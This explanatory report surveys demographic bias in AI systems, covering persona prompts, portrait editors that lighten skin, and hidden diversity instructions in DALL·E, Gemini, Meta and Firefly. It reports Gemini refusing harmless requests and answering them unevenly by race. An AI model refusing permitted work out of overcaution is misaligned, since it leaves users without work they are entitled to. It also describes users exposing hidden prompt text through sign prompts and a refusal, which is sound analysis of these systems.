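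In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether a persona affects reasoning by giving four models 19 personas and 24 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, law and chemistry. In the worst result, GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person", often because it refused to answer and gave the disability as its reason.

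The effects of race and gender were smaller. GPT-3.5 had no significant overall drop with the man, woman and Caucasian personas, but it did significantly worse on four of the 24 sets with the African persona. It lost almost 20% on some sets with the Asian persona. Refusals caused fewer than 11% of the errors for race and gender personas, so when the model made an error, a user would usually see a wrong answer with no hint that the persona was responsible.

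The prompts may have encouraged some of these errors. One told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, and a model that fails a chemistry question could be imitating someone who never studied chemistry. That doesn't justify the result for physical disability, which does not make anyone worse at mathematics. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes had little or no effect. Giving the persona relevant expertise, as in "a physically disabled historian", helped a lot.

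GPT-4-Turbo did better, but 42% of its personas still showed bias. That figure overstates the bias, because a persona was counted as biased if it had a significant drop on just one of the 24 sets, and that many tests will produce some drops by chance.

Newer studies report milder effects. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models including Qwen3-32B classified hate speech using personas that combined race, gender and age. The best-performing personas scored within 1.5 percentage points of the same model without a persona. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found differences of at most 0.8 points between personas in frontier models. The effects were less predictable in smaller models. Every persona raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8 to 13 points, while personas lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

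If every persona shifts accuracy in the same direction, stereotypes about one group can't fully explain the shift. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that even irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, often made models, including the largest ones, perform worse. A fair test of racial bias should therefore compare a Black persona with a White one, or with a persona with an irrelevant detail, as well as with no persona.

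### How the wording of the identity changes the result

Lutz and colleagues tested nine ways of assigning the same identity, combining three formats with three signals of the group. The format could be a command ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a description of someone else ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or a short interview in which the persona states her race and gender. The signal could be a plain label, a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". Every prompt was in English.

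OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas mainly in a language other than English when the prompt used "Think of" and a plain label, but none when the prompt used the interview format. For other groups, the models almost always answered in English. Many Hispanic Americans speak Spanish, but few would answer an English question in Spanish, so the non-English answers are a clear exaggeration.

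Names and interviews also led to fewer distinguishing words in all five models and more varied descriptions in most of them. Wang and colleagues similarly found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" usually made a model sound more like Black people describing themselves than the label "Black man" did. One explanation is that names often appear beside text that the named person wrote, whereas labels tend to appear in text about a group. But names are ambiguous, and the models in Lutz's study sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, describing "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

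For survey answers, wording mattered less than the choice of model. In OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five, the interview format reduced the average distance between its answers and real opinions from about 0.14 to 0.12. Random answers would score 0.25, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than that. Llama usually identified the majority opinion correctly, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%, leaving almost none for minority opinions.

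Explicit labels also have a stronger effect than indirect cues when they describe the user instead of the model's role. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's group to seven models, on tasks such as medical and legal advice. Direct statements such as "I am female" generally produced larger differences between groups than names or earlier conversations did.

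### Where simulated groups match real ones

Persona prompts are most useful for predicting the direction of a difference between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that got the direction right in 84.3% of survey comparisons, against 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographic data. Training on surveys of the same kind made the test easier for the system, but two models the researchers accessed through outside providers still scored 82.9% and 80.9%.

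The size of a difference is harder to predict. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style message before giving their views on government spending. Across messages and issues, the effects on Qwen's personas had a correlation of 0.85 with the effects on real people. But a message about an issue moved the personas' views on that issue by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for real people. A campaign could use such a simulation to choose between two messages, but it would greatly overestimate the effect of the one it chose.

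*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models predicted human responses much better with a persona that gave only an age and a gender than without one. It also found that the models often gave similar answers for groups that disagreed in reality.

Demographic labels also have limited predictive power. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier, which found that attributes such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. Even a perfect simulation would therefore show most of the variation within each group, so a model that gives every 70-year-old Black woman the same opinion is wrong even if that opinion is the most common one.

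The best results come from giving the model far more information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) used two-hour interviews to build simulations of more than 1,000 real Americans. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), these simulations matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. A cheaper option is to build personas from existing survey data. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that these matched real opinions better than personas from the model's general knowledge, most clearly for small demographic groups.

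## When editing a portrait changes the person's race, age or gender

An image editor takes a photograph and an instruction, such as "put her in a business suit", and returns an edited version. The instruction rarely mentions the person's race, gender or age because the photograph already shows them, so they are implied attributes. This makes a failure easier to identify than in a picture generated from text. If an Indian woman asks for a suit and the editor also lightens her skin, it has changed something the photograph already specified, and anyone can see this by comparing the two pictures.

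These changes can happen because many current editors generate a whole new picture, guided by the instruction and by information taken from the original, rather than just painting over part of the photograph. *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that one editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, uses a vision-language model to interpret what the photograph shows and another component to encode how it looks. Because these editors reconstruct the face, their associations between roles and kinds of people can affect it.

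An earlier method, BiasPainter, also compared edited portraits with the original photograph. In *New Job, New Gender?*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected 54 portraits, divided evenly among three races, two genders and three age groups. They had six models edit each portrait using 228 prompts, such as "a person who is a lawyer", none of which mentioned race, gender or age. Software then scored changes in gender, age and skin brightness. A change from man to woman scored +1, and the reverse scored −1. For age and skin brightness, a score of about +1 or −1 meant a clear change.

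When Stable Diffusion 2.1 edited portraits using the word "nurse", the average gender score was 1.0. Half of the portraits already showed women, so the score presumably covers only the men and means that all of them became women. "CEO" scored −1.0 in Stable Diffusion XL. The software's labels matched human labels 90.8% of the time in a sample, but the method used skin brightness as a stand-in for race, so a change in lighting could count as a change of race.

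### Lighter skin and ignored instructions

Seo and colleagues tested newer editors and scored skin tone separately from race. They chose 84 portraits from FairFace, one for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age bands. Three openly available editors applied 20 instructions to each portrait, which produced 5,040 pictures. Ten instructions gave the person a job, such as senior executive, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten involved a vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, getting older or receiving free meals.

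None of the instructions named a race, skin tone or gender. But one placed the person in an area reserved for pregnancy, which arguably implies a woman, and half of the portraits showed men.

The study distinguishes two failures. In soft erasure, the editor returns a picture but ignores the instruction or barely carries it out. For example, a portrait of a Black man in his forties came back almost unchanged after an instruction to show a congenital disability. In stereotype replacement, the editor adds stereotypical demographic features that nobody requested. Instructed to present a Black woman in her thirties as a senior executive, the editor lightened her skin from deep brown to medium tan and changed her hair texture.

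Two vision-language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, scored every picture from 1 to 5 on several scales. For race, 1 meant no change, 3 meant an ambiguous result and 5 meant a complete change.

| Editor | Instruction mostly or fully carried out | Soft erasure | Race ambiguous or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 92.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |
| Step1X-Edit | 74.2% | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 93.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

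Seo and colleagues suggest that safety training may contribute to soft erasure by making editors avoid sensitive subjects. They did not test this, and Step1X-Edit may differ so much from the other two simply because it is a weaker editor. The race column includes any change of race, whether or not the new appearance fits a stereotype of the role, so a cleaner who comes out whiter counts the same as an executive who does.

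The editors lightened people's skin far more often than they changed their race. Depending on the editor, 62% to 71% of the pictures showed lighter skin than the original. Skin was lighter in 72% to 75% of the pictures of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of white people. The relative gap was larger for race changes, which affected 14% of Indian portraits and 1% of white ones. The most affected group depended on the editor.

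| Race in the original portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Each race is represented by only 12 people, so the order of the middle groups could easily change with different portraits. The low figures for white people are more convincing because they appear in all three editors.

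The overall rate of lightening is probably too high because of how the team combined the two judges' scores. When the scores differed by one point, the team averaged them and rounded up. If one judge scored the skin as unchanged and the other as slightly lighter, the picture counted as lighter. If the second judge scored it as slightly darker instead, the picture counted as unchanged. This rule doesn't easily explain why Indian and Black people's skin became lighter so much more often than white people's. But the judges' instructions included the race of the person in the original, which could have influenced their scores.

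Human ratings make that explanation less likely. Thirty people scored 1,000 of the edited pictures, with three people rating each one, and they also found significant racial differences in skin lightening. An early version of the paper described the agreement between the human and automated scores as strong. The current version is more cautious, saying that the raters supported the main trends across groups but that judgments about individual pictures remain subjective. The evidence for a gap between groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

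On average, the edits changed people's apparent age only slightly. FLUX.2-dev scored 2.89 on a scale where 3 means no change and lower scores mean a younger appearance. One of the 20 instructions asked for the person to look thirty years older, so the other edits probably made people look slightly younger.

### A gender test with the answer in the prompt

Seo and colleagues also tested whether a job could override the gender in the photograph. They used 50 sentences adapted from WinoBias, a collection for measuring gender stereotypes in language software. Half were about jobs stereotyped as male and half about those stereotyped as female. FLUX.2-dev matched the stereotype 84% of the time and Qwen-Image-Edit 86%, while the team expected 50% by chance.

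These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. The paper says that the sentences leave gender implicit, but 40 of the 50 contain "he", "she", "his" or "her", and the pronoun always matches the stereotype, as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that had no stereotypes and followed every pronoun would score about 90%, because its output would match the stereotype for all 40 of those sentences and for half of the other ten by chance.

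The editors also received a photograph of a man and a photograph of a woman together. Given the sentence about the lawyer, an editor could make the man the lawyer, which would count as matching the stereotype even if both people's genders stayed the same.

### Describing the face to protect it

In the same study, the researchers tried to reduce unwanted changes without retraining the editors. A vision-language model described seven features of the original portrait: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and anything distinctive, such as glasses or wrinkles. The researchers put this description before the instruction and ran the edit again. For one Black woman, this meant telling the editor to keep her "deep brown skin with warm undertones", round face, broad nose, full lips and braided hair. The researchers left racial labels out of the descriptions because they thought these might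 trigger stereotypes.

They report the results by race for FLUX.2-dev only. A negative number means that the description reduced the unwanted change.

| Race in the original portrait | Race-change score | Skin-tone score | Gender-change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1.48 | −0.72 | −0.89 |
| Indian | −1.23 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| Latino | −1.08 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Southeast Asian | −0.88 | −0.47 | −0.52 |
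| Middle Eastern | −0.79 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
| East Asian | −0.56 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| White | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

White people's portraits had little room for improvement, since their race rarely changed to begin with. The remedy plausibly helped the other groups, but the reported reductions look too large. Across the seven groups, the race-change score fell by an average of 0.87. In the main test, FLUX.2-dev's average score was 1.62, and the lowest possible score is 1, so even a perfect remedy could have reduced it by no more than 0.62. The remedy test used a smaller sample of pictures, which may have contained more severe changes or been scored by different raters.

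The description also made the editors worse at carrying out the instruction, with scores falling by 0.43 points on average. Some of the apparent protection may come from weaker edits, because an editor that changes less of the picture will usually change less of the face. The study did not test a racial label in place of the description, so it can't show that avoiding labels helped.

Wang and colleagues had tried a shorter remedy in their BiasPainter tests, adding an instruction to maintain "the same gender/race/age as the input image" for the job titles that had caused the largest changes. The average bias score fell from 0.98 to 0.40 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.90 to 0.79 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because titles chosen for their extreme scores would tend to score lower on a second test anyway.

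In five of the six models, the job that had most often turned women into men now had a positive score, which would mean that it turned men into women. Either the instruction caused a severe overcorrection or the table is missing some minus signs. In Midjourney the score went from −1.0 to +1.0, so a missing sign there would mean that the instruction had no effect on that job.

### What a change of hairstyle does to the face

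Every instruction in Seo's main test involved a social role or circumstance, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage any edit would cause. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested more ordinary requests on six editing models. They asked for changes to hair, hats, glasses and head direction in photographs of celebrities, without naming a race, gender or age. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, and the study produced about a million images.

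To measure whether the person remained recognisable, they used face-recognition software to compare each result with other photographs of the same celebrity. If *F*₀ is the similarity before editing and *F*ₖ is the similarity after edit *k*, the loss is

loss = ¼ Σ (*F*₀ − *F*ₖ) / *F*₀ × 100%

where the sum covers the four edits. Most editors lost between 22% and 33%. Google's Nano Banana was among the best, at 22% on one set of photographs and 30% on the other. FLUX.1-dev, which its developers had optimised for generating pictures, lost more than 80% on both. Editors generally did worst when asked to turn the head, though a turned head may be harder for the software to match even when the face is right.

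An editor can alter a face considerably without being told anything about the person's role. Only FLUX.1-dev lost more likeness for dark-skinned people in every kind of edit, which seems to conflict with the racial gaps Seo found. This may be because the two studies measured different things. If edited faces drift towards a light-skinned default, a white man may end up looking like a different white man, while an Indian man whose face changes just as much may no longer look Indian. The studies can't confirm this because they used different editors and photographs.

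Nair and colleagues also counted changes that nobody had requested, such as a new hair colour after a request for a bob. They report an average of about 25 per 100 instructions. FLUX.1-dev raises that average, and the other editors made between 14 and 28. Across six editors and four kinds of test, dark-skinned men had the most unrequested changes in 23 of 24 comparisons. In the test that mixed all kinds of edit, the five better editors made 39 to 52 such changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men, compared with 22 to 35 for the next most affected group.

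Facial hair partly explains the difference between men and women, because the software tracked beards and moustaches, and men have more to alter. It doesn't explain the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. Older people also had more unrequested changes in most cases, but the older group contained only eight people in the set of photographs that recorded exact ages. The tracking software agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time, so some of the "changes" are probably labelling errors.

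### When the instruction states a new race or gender

Sometimes the user wants to change the person's gender or race but keep everything else the same. An older editor, InstructPix2Pix, often failed at this. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, to get pairs of pictures that differed in nothing else. Five people checked each pair, and the team kept it only if at least three judged that the sex had changed correctly and the rest of the face was consistent with the original.

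Only 230 of 720 pairs (32%) from one collection passed, and 144 of 632 (23%) from another. The paper doesn't separate the pairs where the sex failed to change from those where something else changed too. It does report that the editor also tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. The checkers were told not to reject a picture for that alone, so the pass rates would have been lower under a stricter rule.

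Nano Banana Pro, a newer editor from Google, did much better in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 48 photographs of people at work and made ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders. They gave the editor a target, such as "Asian female", and told it to change only the face, to preserve details such as the background, clothing, pose, expression and approximate age, and to avoid caricature.

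In a sample of the 480 results, GPT-4o recognised the stated race and gender 97.9% of the time. The pictures changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it, so the editor mostly preserved the clothes and background. Expressions were less stable, and in 12.1% of the pictures the person's expression differed from the most common one among the versions of that photograph. This measure compares the edited versions only with one another, so it would miss a serious person being made to smile in all ten.

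Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the person remained recognisable. It is hard to say what the right answer would be, because changing someone's apparent race changes some of the features by which people recognise them. The researchers ran into this problem when they showed pairs of the edited pictures to other AI models. They first described each pair as "the SAME person in two versions", but later decided this was ambiguous and changed the description to "two different people edited from the same original photograph".

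## Hidden diversity instructions, from DALL·E 2 to Gemini

Most of the failures described so far were unintended results of associations a model had learned. With a diversity instruction, the developer deliberately adds text asking for varied people, usually where the user can't see it, to correct a skewed default.

### Why developers add the words

Image generators reproduce the skew in their training pictures, which come mostly from American and European websites. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering those pictures can make the skew worse.

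Editing the prompt is also much cheaper than fixing the data. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) contrasts changing the prompt with filtering billions of captioned pictures or training the model further on human feedback. A chatbot with users all over the world usually doesn't know who is asking or whom they expect to see. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* argued that offering several kinds of people makes the user more likely to be happy with the first set of pictures.

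This can go wrong when the prompt already implies an ethnicity. Suppose the software adds an ethnicity to the prompt for each picture in a set of four, choosing evenly among five groups, one of which is white. For "a person walking a dog", any result is acceptable. For "a German soldier in 1943", the image model might receive "a South Asian German soldier in 1943" and draw that. The mistake is already in the prompt, so a model that follows prompts well will reproduce it more reliably than one that follows them poorly.

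Under this invented rule, the chance that all four soldiers are white is (1/5)⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that none of them is white is (4/5)⁴, or about 41%. So a rule that treats all five groups identically would often produce a set with no white people, and a user who asked for German soldiers could easily conclude that the software was avoiding white people.

### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished signs

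OpenAI announced its first diversity instruction on 18 July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It did not explain how the "new technique" worked, but said it applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The question also didn't measure whether the pictures still matched their prompts.

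Users worked out the technique almost immediately. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) reports that Andy Baio posted a test on Twitter the same day. He gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", so if the software added a word to the end, the image model would treat it as the text of the sign. The pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian".

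New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His prompt "a person holding a sign that says" produced an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". When he asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign, he got a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. The signs were also a small backfire, because words meant to describe the person ended up on an object, much as "black" and "white" ended up on the shirts in Sora's videos.

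OpenAI's rule applied only when a prompt left out race or gender, so it should have left stated attributes unchanged. But it could have changed attributes that were only implied, for example by adding "Asian" and "female" to "a medieval pope". It is unclear what happened to prompts that stated only one of the two, such as "a female firefighter".

Offert and Phan objected that adding hidden words to prompts "did not fix the model but the user". That is accurate, since DALL·E 2 itself was no less skewed than before. But someone who types "firefighter" and wants varied pictures gets them whether the change is made to the model or to the prompt. The objection is stronger when the added words are wrong, because the user can't see or delete them.

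### DALL·E 3 and the potato kings

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI stopped adding a word or two to prompts and instead had ChatGPT rewrite the whole prompt. In an early trial, the people pictured tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to make the rewritten prompts specify more varied people.

OpenAI compared the original instructions with the tuned ones, and also tried having a second language model rewrite the prompt again. The scores in the table measure how closely each version matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted. They combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to one another.

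| Second rewrite | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a specially trained GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions and no second rewrite. It reasonably chose this version, which scored 64.0, over better ones that would have made the system slower and more complex. The combined score doesn't show how often the rewriting kept an attribute stated in the prompt.

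Early versions of the rewriter sometimes added people to scenes that didn't call for them. In one of OpenAI's examples, it added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings and their potato subjects. It inserted ethnicities whether or not they suited the subject, and the same problem arises with a German soldier. Even an appropriate addition could have side effects. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed as well as the man.

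The instruction also worked inconsistently on the ordinary prompts it was meant for. When Brookings tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, the prompt "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but "rich people" on its own gained no mention of diversity. The phrase "a group of" seemed to be the trigger. Even with that phrase, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed any variety in skin tone. For "a successful person", which lacks the phrase, all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man, and none of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

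### Gemini's soldiers and senators

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024. A week later it renamed the chatbot Gemini, as SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) recounts. Google's announcement of the image feature, *Bard’s latest updates*, named the model as Imagen 2. Some later papers wrongly name Imagen 3, which Gemini did not use until August. The announcement listed safeguards against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures and against pictures of named people, but did not mention any effort to vary race or gender.

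The controversy began in the third week of February with prompts that stated a gender and a nationality but no race. A former Google employee posted the results for prompts including "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", and nearly all of the women appeared to be people of colour. When Robertson tried "an American woman" for *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, two of the women in the results looked white, so Gemini did not exclude white people every time.

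Other users then asked for historical figures, whose identities imply their race and gender. One widely shared post showed the results for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America": a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. The same account showed an Indian woman and a Black man as popes. The Associated Press reported in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* that it could not verify the prompts behind the viral pictures. A user could have asked for "diverse Founding Fathers" and left that part out of the screenshot.

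Robertson's tests are better evidence. A colleague asked Gemini for "a German soldier from 1943" and got what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Robertson asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and got three women of colour and an Asian American man, described as "diverse" senators. Two Black men sat in the Senate in the 1870s, but no woman served until 1922. When Robertson asked for "the Founding Fathers", the subject of much of the outrage, Gemini returned groups of almost exclusively white men. Google may already have started to change the system by then, or the results may have varied between requests.

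Asking Gemini for historical accuracy did not prevent inaccurate images. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) includes Gemini's response to a request for a "historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" among its examples.

Some of the examples were less absurd than critics claimed. The Washington Post points out that several cardinals considered likely to succeed Pope Francis were Black, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. This makes a Black pope or Viking possible, though it doesn't justify the female pope. But a user who asks for "a pope" or "a Viking" without further detail probably wants a typical one.

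Nobody measured how common the problem was. Shortly before Google switched the feature off, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for images of a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple. Gemini drew white people for all six prompts, none of which stated a race.

### Requests for white people

Gemini also refused prompts that stated a race, but unevenly. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports requests made by the outlet's journalists and by users on X.

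| Request | Gemini's response |
|---|---|
| a white person | Refused |
| a Black person | Refused, but offered images celebrating Black people's achievements |
| achievements of white people | Declined |
| achievements of Black, Native American or Asian people | Provided images |
| a white family | Refused |
| a Black family | Drew a young Black man and woman |
| a white, "Caucasian" or "European" scientist | Refused |

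The "achievements" requests are weaker evidence than the two family requests. For Black people's achievements, Gemini showed Maya Angelou, Thurgood Marshall, Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey. Google had built the image generator to avoid drawing named people, so the chatbot was probably retrieving existing pictures. The family prompts differed only in the stated race, and Gemini drew the Black family but refused to draw the white one. It replied that it could not generate images that specified ethnicity or race, though it did so for the Black family.

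Here the user had stated a race and got no picture. The evidence is single attempts and screenshots, so it can't be used to estimate a refusal rate. Still, several people independently found the same asymmetry. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes one user who had made a game of trying to get "a Caucasian male" and had not yet succeeded.

### The pause and Google's two causes

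Google first responded on Wednesday 21 February, saying that generating a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, added that Google would keep varying people for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would adjust the system for historical prompts. The next morning, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

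On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller explanation with two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

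Raghavan also wrote that a user who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical setting, should "absolutely" get a picture that matches. In this report's terms, Google accepted that its diversity instruction should apply only to open attributes, which the prompt neither states nor implies.

The first cause fits the soldiers and senators well, but the second explains only some of the refusals. Gemini was overcautious about subjects other than race. In tests on the day of Raghavan's post, the Associated Press found that it would not make pictures of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. But if Gemini had been cautious about race in general, it should have refused to draw the Black family as well as the white one. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw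 any particular group, but he did not explain why it treated one group worse.

The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that he promised better launch procedures and more thorough testing, and expected to relaunch the service within weeks.

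### What Google did to the prompts

Raghavan's word "tuning" could refer to further training of a model, to written instructions or to both. Most accounts assume that Gemini's language model rewrote prompts, as ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. Ars Technica reported that it seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before sending the prompt to the image model. This rests partly on a user's claim to have got Gemini to describe the process. Such a description is poor evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible but false account of its own instructions.

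A screenshot reproduced by Know Your Meme is more convincing. A user asked Gemini for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined but offered a text description incorporating "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. Gemini had apparently treated hidden text as part of the user's message, so its refusal exposed the instruction much as the signs had in DALL·E 2.

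Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post a second possible explanation: Google might have generated more pictures than it displayed, say ten, and then shown the four with the darkest skin. That could change the mix of people shown for "a chef". It is a less likely explanation for the German soldiers, because the image model would first have had to draw an Asian woman in a wartime German uniform without being asked for one.

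Google declined to answer the Post's questions. Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* acknowledges that outsiders don't know for certain whether Gemini transformed prompts. Hidden text is very likely, given the screenshot and Gemini's remark about "diverse" senators. Outsiders still don't know the exact wording, how the system chose which groups to add, or whether the training of Imagen 2 also contributed.

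Many accounts also treat the two failures as one. Platformer, for example, attributed the refusals to prompt rewriting. But adding "South Asian" to a prompt changes the image and gives the chatbot no obvious reason to decline. Raghavan separates the two, which makes more sense, even if his explanation of the refusals is incomplete.

### The same pictures from Meta and Adobe

Meta had the same problem as Google. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) describes tests of Meta's Imagine tool a week after Google's pause. A request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a racially mixed group. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women.

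For "Professional American football players", which states no gender, every picture showed women. A set with no men in it is as uniform as the default it was presumably meant to fix. Meta did not immediately comment, so the cause is again an inference, though Ars Technica had noticed signs of inserted diversity terms in Meta's tool the previous December. A month later, the company's generator failed to draw mixed-race couples, so any push for variety evidently hadn't made it good at following a stated race.

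The most relevant test of stated attributes is in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024). Albergotti asked Firefly for a comic book character who was an old white man. Only one of the four pictures matched the stated race, gender and age, while the others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Firefly also drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787.

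One set of four pictures proves little, but an Adobe customer had complained of the same problem in May 2023. The customer wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white character. The pattern also fits Firefly's mixed results in the tests by Shin and colleagues. OpenAI's 2022 rule skipped prompts that named a race or gender, so it should have left all of these requests unchanged.

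Adobe called the pictures "inadvertently off base" and said Firefly was not meant for photorealistic depictions of historical events, which doesn't address the complaint of the customer with the comic. The company mentioned diverse training data and the possibility of retraining or adjusting filters, so it isn't clear that hidden text caused Firefly's problem.

### Politics, a blunt rule or too little testing

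Many critics blamed Google's politics. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Gemini's programming "racist" and "anti-civilizational". The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a more considered argument, which Albergotti summarises: an out-of-control company culture had put extreme left-wing views into the product. A letter to Google dated 28 February 2024, published by the Montana Department of Justice (2024), accused the company of promising accuracy while designing Gemini to favour a political agenda. The letter also cited text answers, including one about the origin of COVID-19.

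Gemini's uneven refusals, and the reasons it gave for them, are the best evidence for this view. When asked to celebrate white people's achievements, Gemini responded with a recognisable political argument that no user had asked for, saying that the media had historically favoured white people and that focusing on them risked "perpetuating that imbalance".

Albergotti disagreed with Thompson, citing Adobe's Firefly. Adobe has a more traditional culture than Google and little history of employee activism, and it trained Firefly on stock and openly licensed pictures, yet Firefly produced much the same results. Albergotti concluded that the fault was inherent in the technology, since language models had trouble distinguishing when their designers wanted variety from when they wanted accuracy. The comparison weakens the idea that Google's culture was uniquely to blame. But "inherent" goes too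 far, because someone at each company presumably chose to push for variety, and Ars Technica credited OpenAI with refining its instructions until DALL·E 3 mostly avoided the problem.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, called the feature "well-intended" but conceded that Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures, according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, and that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time available.

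Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the errors mostly on "not thorough testing", according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He was surely right that testing would have caught them, since journalists reproduced them within a few attempts, using prompts that any list of historical subjects would include. But poor testing explains only why Google released the feature in that state, not why Gemini added ethnicities to soldiers or treated the word "white" as suspect.

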